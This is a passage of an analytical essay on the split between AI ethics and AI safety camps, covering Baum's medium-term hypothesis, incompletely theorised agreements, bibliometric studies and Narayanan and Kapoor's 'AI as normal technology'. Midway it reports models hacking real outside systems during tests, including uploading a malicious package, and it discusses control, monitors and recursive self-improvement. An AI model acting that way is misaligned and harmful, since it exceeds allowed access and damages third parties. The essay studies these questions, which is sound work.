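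That wording shows the problem with the new dividing line. Two people can accept the duty and still disagree about every design, because one is thinking of defendants in court today and the other of human extinction. Baum accepted that societalists would keep arguing about which effects matter most and regarded this as normal politics, but that was the original dispute. His societalists would also include someone who wants to build superintelligence quickly to cure diseases and someone who wants to ban it.

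Baum rewrote Crawford's complaint about distraction to show how it might sound if she directed it at intellectualists. His version presents discrimination and the threat to humanity's existence as serious issues that both deserve attention, and it leaves out her objection that one was taking attention from the other.

### A period both camps might care about

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum presents the medium-term hypothesis that AI will go through an intermediate period that matters to both camps. Presentists lose interest as they look further ahead, because it becomes less clear what engineers will build. Futurists become more interested as human-level AI gets closer, because the systems and institutions that exist just before it will influence how it turns out.

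This hypothesis could fail if there is what Baum called a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. Suppose presentists care about the next 10 years and futurists care about the 10 years before human-level AI. If such AI is 15 years away, both camps care about years 5 to 10. If it is 40 years away, neither cares about years 10 to 30. The hypothesis is therefore most likely to hold if human-level AI is fairly near, or if AI and its problems change slowly enough that work on today's systems stays relevant.

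Baum examined four areas and found mixed support. Governance institutions were the most promising because they last a long time. The UN Security Council, for example, still has the same permanent members as after the Second World War. An international body created to deal with today's AI might still be operating when human-level AI arrives. Baum was less sure whether rival developers would cooperate on safety, since treaties are hard to negotiate and voluntary groups were still new.

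For companies, he thought much depended on whether research towards AGI would make money along the way. He couldn't tell in 2020, but several companies now sell language models while trying to build AGI, so the same business decisions can matter to both camps.

Armed forces plan decades ahead, which also favours the hypothesis, but a war could change their plans suddenly. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He had recalled that the United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

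Baum reasoned about what presentists and futurists ought to find important, but did not ask any of them. He acknowledged that their actual reactions mattered more. A critic who wants to help people harmed by software today may see no reason to spend time on the AI of the 2030s.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that futurists should pay attention to present issues because today's policies, research and collaborations could affect outcomes much later. They suggested that presentists, in return, could use futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

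This exchange seems to favour the futurists, who would gain a chance to influence laws and habits that may last until advanced AI arrives. The forecasts would not appeal to someone like Andrew Ng, who doubts that anyone can plan for such machines, and they may be useless to a lawyer challenging a biased risk score.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas asked less of each side. In *Bridging the Gap*, they recommended what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. This suits cases where people need to act soon, before they can settle their deeper disagreements. One precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies supported.

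Suppose a city is considering whether to ban the police from using face recognition. A presentist might support the ban because the software misidentifies people from minorities, and a futurist because it could help a future dictatorship become permanent. They can agree on the ban without accepting each other's reasons. Stix and Maas thought that such agreements could also cover disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that criminals might misuse.

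They also admitted that these agreements can be brittle. If developers made face recognition equally accurate for everyone, the presentist in this example might stop supporting the ban, even though the futurist's reason for it would be just as strong. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Worse, the two sides may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible" AI, that doesn't commit anyone to action.

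Stix and Maas drew on the history of other technologies to argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. By contrast, Stix and Maas thought nanotechnology researchers had missed an opportunity to shape policy because they quarrelled in public.

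The missile example is good evidence for cooperation, but not for cooperation without shared reasons, because those scientists were spreading a common theory of nuclear deterrence. Three chosen cases also can't show how often a united group of experts gets its way.

Military use is the best example in AI of the two camps backing the same measure. Stix and Maas describe how activists, lawyers and institutions from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute, have worked together for years on international regulation.

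The camps split in 2023 over the same institute's call for a pause in AI development, and again two months later over a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recorded some of the reactions to the statement. Ryan Calo replied that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, spreading unreliable information and using up natural resources. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that it was meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI law.

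The idea of an incompletely theorised agreement helps explain the difference. Campaigners on military AI could support a rule without agreeing on why it was needed. The extinction statement gave a reason but proposed no rule, so critics who rejected the reason had nothing else in it to endorse. The pause letter proposed a measure, but surrounded it with warnings about powerful digital minds, which some critics considered hype.

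### One chart for every risk

Sætra and Danaher thought the two camps could argue more productively if they charted each danger by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, as risk managers in business often do. In Sætra and Danaher's tentative chart, human extinction caused by runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact. Discrimination by AI systems is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact.

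Managers can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (by buying insurance, for example) or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company might work to prevent a spill this year while also planning for a future in which it must emit less carbon. Its executives would not usually accuse each other of creating a distraction. Sætra and Danaher hoped that people in AI could similarly discuss whether someone had overestimated a particular risk, or whether regulators had too little time to deal with both immediate and long-term risks.

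But a company has one budget and a board that can settle arguments about it, and nobody has that authority over presentists and futurists. The two camps also disagree about where the risks belong on the chart. Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for instance, would place an existential catastrophe at opposite ends of the likelihood scale. The chart would make their disagreement clearer but wouldn't give them a way to resolve it.

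Sætra and Danaher recognised that some critics would refuse to take part. Emily Bender had said that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. For critics like her, choosing which risks to put on the chart is already political.

### The case that the division is real

Bender's refusal makes sense if the camps disagree about more than probabilities. They often explain the same failure differently. Suppose a hospital uses software to find the patients who most need extra care, and the software estimates need from past spending. It gives poor patients low scores because hospitals have spent less on them. Someone trained in AI safety might say the designers chose the wrong objective, since spending is not the same as illness. Someone trained in AI ethics might ask why hospitals spent less on these patients and who decided to rely on the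 software. Both explanations are correct, but the first leads to a technical repair and the second to a change in how the hospital treats people.

The two camps also disagree about who gets to define a catastrophe. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reject this way of ranking harms. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he represented all of humanity. They argue that people in AI safety treat a harm as a catastrophe if it would reach that man, but treat lasting harm to Black people as mere "bias".

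As evidence, Silva and Oduro point to the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. These set thresholds at which a company must act because a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Most include no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination in some form. The frameworks show a difference in what companies treat as an emergency. They are weaker evidence of the reason for it, since a company might leave discrimination out of its safety framework because another document covers it.

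Money and power also divide the camps. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* notes that Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy believer in longtermism, co-founded the most prominent centres for AI safety. Many leading critics of AI's present harms, by contrast, are women or people of colour, and one of them, Timnit Gebru, lost her job at Google in a dispute over her research. The essay describes the debate as a contest over who controls resources and who is held accountable. If a critic thinks the main problem is that a few companies have too much power, she has reason to oppose a safety law that lets those companies test their own models, even if the tests are good.

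The same essay adds a third camp, the "warriors", who see AI mainly as a matter of national security and competition with China. So even if presentists and futurists settled their differences, they could still lose the argument over policy to the warriors.

These are good reasons to expect the division to last, but they don't rule out cooperation, since people with different values and funders have worked together on military AI.

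### How far apart the researchers are

Several researchers have tried to measure the divide by analysing published papers. They compare AI safety with AI ethics, which correspond only roughly to futurism and presentism. Many people in AI safety study existing systems, and most people who build AI systems work in neither field.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, then examined who had co-written papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

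To see how much of the pattern might be due to chance, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels and measured the network again.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

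A "step" here is one co-authorship, so two people who have each written a paper with the same third person are two steps apart. The first row shows a real but moderate separation. Roytburg and Miller also stress, correctly, that the connection between the fields depends on a small number of people. But the last two rows show that this would be almost as true if the labels meant nothing, because a few very prolific authors connect the whole network. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, meaning that their work contained keywords from both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other.

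Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh approached the question by examining what AI safety researchers study. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, found 2,666 papers, and added 117 by following references. After reading them, they kept 383. They sorted the dangers in these papers into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", such as a program misclassifying an image because it is slightly corrupted. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included work on superintelligent machines and existential risk.

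Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than the fear of extinction and resembles safety engineering for aircraft or medicines. Their method made this result more likely. They searched for words beginning with "robust", which brings in many papers about noisy data, and they left out the online forums that host much of the discussion of existential risk. They also stopped searching in November 2023. Still, their review shows that a presentist could support a large amount of the work done under the name of safety.

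Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers by 1,282 to 1,213. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. That gap comes partly from the definitions, because a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people.

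Even with this narrower definition, few of the safety papers were about the dangers that futurists talk about most. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling AI, deceptive AI, biological weapons or tests for dangerous capabilities. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding how models work, finding ways to make them misbehave, or training them to behave better. Researchers can do all of this work on existing models, whatever they believe about the future.

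Silva and Oduro also compared Roytburg and Miller's categories with their own. They agreed with Roytburg and Miller on 81% of the papers the pair had labelled ethics, but on only 27% of those labelled safety. They put another 31% of the safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The size of the gap between the fields therefore depends a good deal on how one defines safety.

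Some people do work across the divide. The informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included Whittlestone, Maas and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had all proposed ways to bring the camps together, and Roel Dobbe, a co-author of the AI Now Institute's 2018 report on AI's social effects. But reviewing a report doesn't mean agreeing with it, and at least three of the four already favoured cooperation.

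Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests, in which a model would have to both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. Silva and Oduro's survey gives an example of why this might help. Several papers found that methods for removing toxic language from AI systems harmed speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, although the methods were meant to make the systems safer. A team that tested only for toxic language could have counted such a method as a success.

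## What does a focus on present AI mean once present systems are general?

People who want attention to go to existing AI have to change what they study as engineers build new kinds. Baum expected this. "What is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI," he wrote, and people concerned with near-term effects would then "switch over" to it, provided that AI researchers still thought it normal to care about society. By the end of 2026, AI had changed enough to test his prediction.

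### Problems that stopped being hypothetical

When Andrew Ng compared fear of dangerous AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars, no program had done anything much like what people feared. That is no longer true of hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

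Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered companies' systems. These incidents were closer to the imaginary office robot knocking over a vase than to deliberate harm.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every run they completed, the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without help, though nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the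 network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

AI also began to solve famous problems in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As the table grows, a computer can still find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that it cannot do the same for the permanent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of AI, also appeared that month.

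All of these systems are near-term AI by Baum's definition because they exist. A presentist can still put biased risk scores ahead of hacking by AI agents, but now has to argue that the scores matter more and can't dismiss the hacking as speculation. Loi and colleagues, who reject AGI as the focus of debate, write that "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". Present systems provide less evidence about extinction. A model that recklessly enters a company's network is some evidence that people can lose control of AI temporarily, but not much evidence about whether they could lose it permanently.

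### Did general systems need a different kind of research?

Ben Goertzel's core hypothesis implies that mainstream researchers would not arrive at broad and adaptable AI by improving narrow systems. Large language models are strong evidence against the claim about breadth. Their basic training task is to predict the next word, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was already using word prediction to recognise speech in the 1970s. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's models, came out of work on machine translation.

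In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" that fits this history better. Each step builds on the ones below it and reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Programmers once had to work out the logic for every task. With machine learning they only had to collect examples, and with a language model they can often just ask. On this view, narrow and general AI differ in degree, and researchers can move from one to the other without changing fields.

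Goertzel's side can point out that OpenAI and DeepMind, which did much to produce these models, had set out to build general intelligence. A company that only wanted better translation would have had little reason to spend so much on a model that could also write software. The ambition of the AGI minority probably mattered, even though the methods came largely from the mainstream. But the hypothesis was about the research, and having an unusual goal does not make the research itself unusual.

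The other part of the hypothesis, about adaptability, is still open. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that people improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it. They can sleep on it and return the next day better able to solve it, which he said current AI can't do. He also thought that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that lead to great discoveries. The November proofs make that second claim harder to defend. When Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

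Goertzel's hypothesis will prove mostly wrong if developers give models the ability to keep learning by extending their current methods, and partly right if this requires a fundamentally new design. Many builders who never cared about AGI now work on general systems because those were the systems that worked.

### From capability to use

The ladder is a small part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which has become the most developed successor to presentism. The essay followed their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which came from a project about AI's present and near-term effects. They accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they expect the transformation to take decades and to leave people in control, as earlier transformations did. They mean the label as a description of current AI, a prediction and a piece of advice. They present the prediction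 as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

Their argument begins with the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. A new capability passes through several stages before it changes an economy. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, and the obstacles come from the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
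| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people take to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The need to reorganise workplaces and change rules |

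Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driving with chess to show why products take time to develop. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Adapting to a new technology can take even longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom.

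Presentists distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer also has to judge which argument to make. They argue that the easier a task is to score automatically, the less it resembles the work professionals are paid for.

Narayanan's later work adds the problem of reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time may handle 70% of tasks perfectly and always fail at the rest, so a company can give it just the tasks it handles. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, so someone has to check everything. According to Narayanan, the tests his team examined gave both agents the same score. When the team measured models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.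 He concluded that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, work where mistakes have serious consequences, and run without supervision all at once.

His figures for software show how a dramatic improvement in one skill can have a modest effect. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the total. So imagine a project that takes 30 weeks, 10 of them spent coding, and suppose that AI makes the coding ten times faster:

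20 + 1 = 21 weeks

The engineers finish about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would still need 20 weeks. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing, which would shrink the gain further.

### Control without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone could agree with their argument about the economy but not with their argument about safety. They think people who fear superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so for them the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and they think people can win it.

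They also think many tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Narayanan's example is that nobody can precisely predict the weather a year from now, because tiny differences in today's atmosphere grow into large ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeats two predictions of this kind, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it will not do meaningfully better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because either could turn out to be clearly wrong.

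They concluded that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a machine the right goals, and said this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". People would limit what AI systems may do and keep enough points at which a person can check or stop them. In his keynote, Narayanan said that if an AI owned and ran companies and hired and fired people, it would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity whether or not the AI had good goals. He would rather stop people from giving AI such power than hope that it used the power well.

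The hacking incidents give mixed evidence for this claim. The cause was an ordinary mistake in setting up a test, which engineers know how to prevent. That fits the idea of AI as a powerful tool that needs careful handling. But several leading developers had every reason to be careful and still lost control of what their models could reach. After that, the outcome depended on the model's behavior, and a model that responded to the signs that the network was real might have stopped. Control and alignment therefore seem to work better as two layers of protection than as alternatives, and control looks harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025.

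They may since have come to hold a similar view. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours "a broad portfolio of defenses", with alignment as one part.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better able to withstand disasters, an approach they call resilience. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their proposals include protecting democratic institutions, building up technical and policy skills for defence, and taking steps that would help however AI develops. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in a few hands by restricting who can build or release it.

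In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain the difference by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require material such as enriched uranium, which is hard to get and which inspectors can track. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop AI from spreading, a government would eventually have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use those months to pay people who report software flaws, help hospitals and schools test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic biology. These measures would also help against criminals who don't use AI.

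Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from the history of computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have long worked at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. These programs turned out to help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. But the same history includes a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this transition to be smooth either.

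Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. AI's makers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do, and Thompson thought this set AI apart from earlier inventions. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption protects workers but does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

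Attackers can usually adopt AI faster than defenders can. A criminal can try a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital has to find the money, hire someone, test the software and train its staff. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take years to adapt, that delay is reassuring for jobs but worrying for security.

Events in Britain suggest that both the policy and the worry are sound. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Resilience would have worked, but many victims didn't have it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government, too, has a poor record on this kind of patient work.

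### How this differs from presentism

Like the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor dislike treating the course of technology as inevitable, and they agree with Ng that some things lie too far ahead to plan for. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to foresee computers. They decline to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but still under human control.

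But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's effects will probably take decades and leave people in charge is a forecast, and a more ambitious one than Ng or Oren Etzioni made. Ng said the future was too uncertain to work on. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they would write less about what AI is doing now or will do soon, and they renamed their newsletter. They now write about what they call the medium term, the period in which Baum hoped presentists and futurists would find common interests.

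The policy advice differs too. A presentist critic such as Kate Crawford wants rules for the software that courts and employers use today, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue against drastic rules for superintelligence. A legal scholar notes in a review for Jotwell, a journal that recommends new scholarship, that their argument doesn't rule out laws on the harms that generative AI already causes, so someone could accept all of it and still want strict laws on deepfakes.

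Some of the dispute has thus moved from which AI deserves attention to how quickly a society changes when it gets a powerful new tool. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) described a similar divide among experts, between "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They argued that the two groups disagree less about the technology than about the history of technological change, including whether progress speeds up indefinitely or levels off. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either group, since they expect profound change at an ordinary speed.

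### Replies from people who expect faster change

The most prominent opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say he saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the central point of disagreement and was surprised that they had barely discussed it. If AI can improve itself, the speed of past technologies may be a poor guide, because technologies such as electricity could not improve themselves.

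Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that the main obstacles lie outside the AI. Redesigning its own software doesn't let an AI shorten a clinical trial, which may need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to cure cancer in a week, but a weaker argument for a permanent limit. Kapoor and colleagues now want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. If people can shorten the trials, a very capable AI might help them, and it might also suggest ways to reduce other obstacles. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

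Alexander also doubted that people are close to the limit of what is possible at tasks such as forecasting, because humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible election forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never relied on biology. They claimed that trained teams with good data and simple software can already make forecasts almost as accurate as the evidence allows. A contest between such teams and the best AI would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about evolution.

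The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks everything depends on whether AI will eventually do all that people can do. If it does, no jobs will remain, almost by definition. In the software example, Narayanan's limit of 20 weeks holds only while people do the deciding and delivering. If AI did all three parts ten times faster, the project would take 3 weeks instead of 21. As a method, theahura suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job and training the next model on the recordings.

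Narayanan's best response is that some work stays with people by choice. A company may want a named engineer to answer for its software, and a legislature may require a doctor to sign a prescription, however good the machine is. But competition would put pressure on such choices, so his response is partly a hope that politics will protect them. He acknowledged in his keynote that keeping people in control would be hard and would take policy and politics.

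Other critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone could call machines with nearly human minds "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have shown what they were arguing against.

Evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their own favour raises a further difficulty for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, forecast in 2021 what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. They take this as a sign that society is harder to predict than technology. If so, their own forecast is of the less reliable kind, because it is chiefly about society.

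### The economy in 2026

In 2025, when people from *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Economic data so far support them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before. That was at the low end of its range over the past two years, during which AI had improved enormously.

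But a fairly large effect would not show up in national figures. Suppose AI raised productivity by 40% over four years in jobs that produce 5% of the economy's output, and did nothing elsewhere. Total productivity would rise by 2%, or about half a percentage point a year, which normal fluctuations could hide. The figures also don't help much in deciding between the two forecasts, because both camps expect a period in which AI is impressive and the economy looks ordinary, and they disagree about how long it will last.

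Observers of everyday AI use reach a similar conclusion. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who follows AI models closely, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the whole revolution might take a century. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

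The evidence about jobs is less clear than Narayanan suggests. He points out that employment of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace them. He also says that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, yet in their 2025 essay he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with "substantial job losses". Translators may have lost well-paid work while their numbers held steady, but the two statements need reconciling before either can count as evidence.

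### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The other test, inside the laboratories, has produced results less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. These findings are what the software example would predict.

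Within two months, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company may have sped up after the period covered by its October report, or he may have used the term to mean any use of AI in research, which would fit with steady progress. An executive describing new products also has a reason to make them sound remarkable. The October report gives figures, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers.

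Data from OpenAI point the other way. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown. The faster fall casts doubt, at least for OpenAI, on Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion in 2025 that AI research was stuck on established ideas, with ever more papers and few new directions. But the measurement doesn't identify the cause, and better prediction of code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software.

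METR also studied Anthropic, at the company's request. It estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years of progress in one year, judged by the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.8 of the extra year. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warns against relying on this estimate. METR described it as very uncertain, Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication, and the report came out about two weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify assuming that AI assistance contributed nothing.

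None of this contradicts the main claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will affect society slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a sudden breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about this claim. Their view is therefore harder to refute with laboratory advances, but they also can't count a disappointing model as support. A rapid change in how most people work could refute their view, but that has not appeared.

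### Who has changed their mind

Narayanan has moved furthest. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 he told the conference that it was achievable in the laboratory, and that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. Part of the change is in what counts as self-improvement. He pointed out that a company could claim it when a model had merely tried many small adjustments to its successor and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be a far greater achievement.

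He also agreed, in one sense, with people who say that AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as organisations learn to use them. Futurists may take this view as support for their claim that AGI has arrived, and presentists may take it as support for theirs that the important work lies in offices, hospitals and courts.

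Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani have since founded STABL, a research organisation, to study the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. It plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected AI agents' papers on open-ended research problems. The founders criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and people who defend existing institutions against any change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

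Other critics have not followed them. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, titled her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She noted that the new phrase is rhetorically very different from the "snake oil" of the earlier book. For someone who wants schools to be able to refuse AI, a theory about how everyone will gradually adopt it is little better than a theory about superintelligence. Ng was still comparing extinction warnings to science fiction in September 2026.

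So Baum's prediction has come partly true. Many builders took up general AI once it worked, as one would expect, since their only objection had been that it was out of reach. Among the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor switched to what had been long-term AI without adopting the futurists' view of it. Watters's refusal shows why other critics may never switch. They object to how companies and institutions use AI, and a more capable model gives them no reason to stop objecting.

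The most surprising sign of a shift is that Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of AI hype, now thinks lawmakers should consider regulating a kind of AI system that nobody has built. Commenting on a chart of how much work Anthropic had automated, he wrote that automating tasks is a long way from an intelligence explosion. But he singled out "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, as the point at which human control could break down, and he called it a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. In their reply to Thompson, he and Kapoor had said that restrictions based on anticipated harm need an especially strong justification, and a rule against full self-improvement would be one of those restrictions. The rule would meet another of their objections, though, because it would fall on the company creating the danger.
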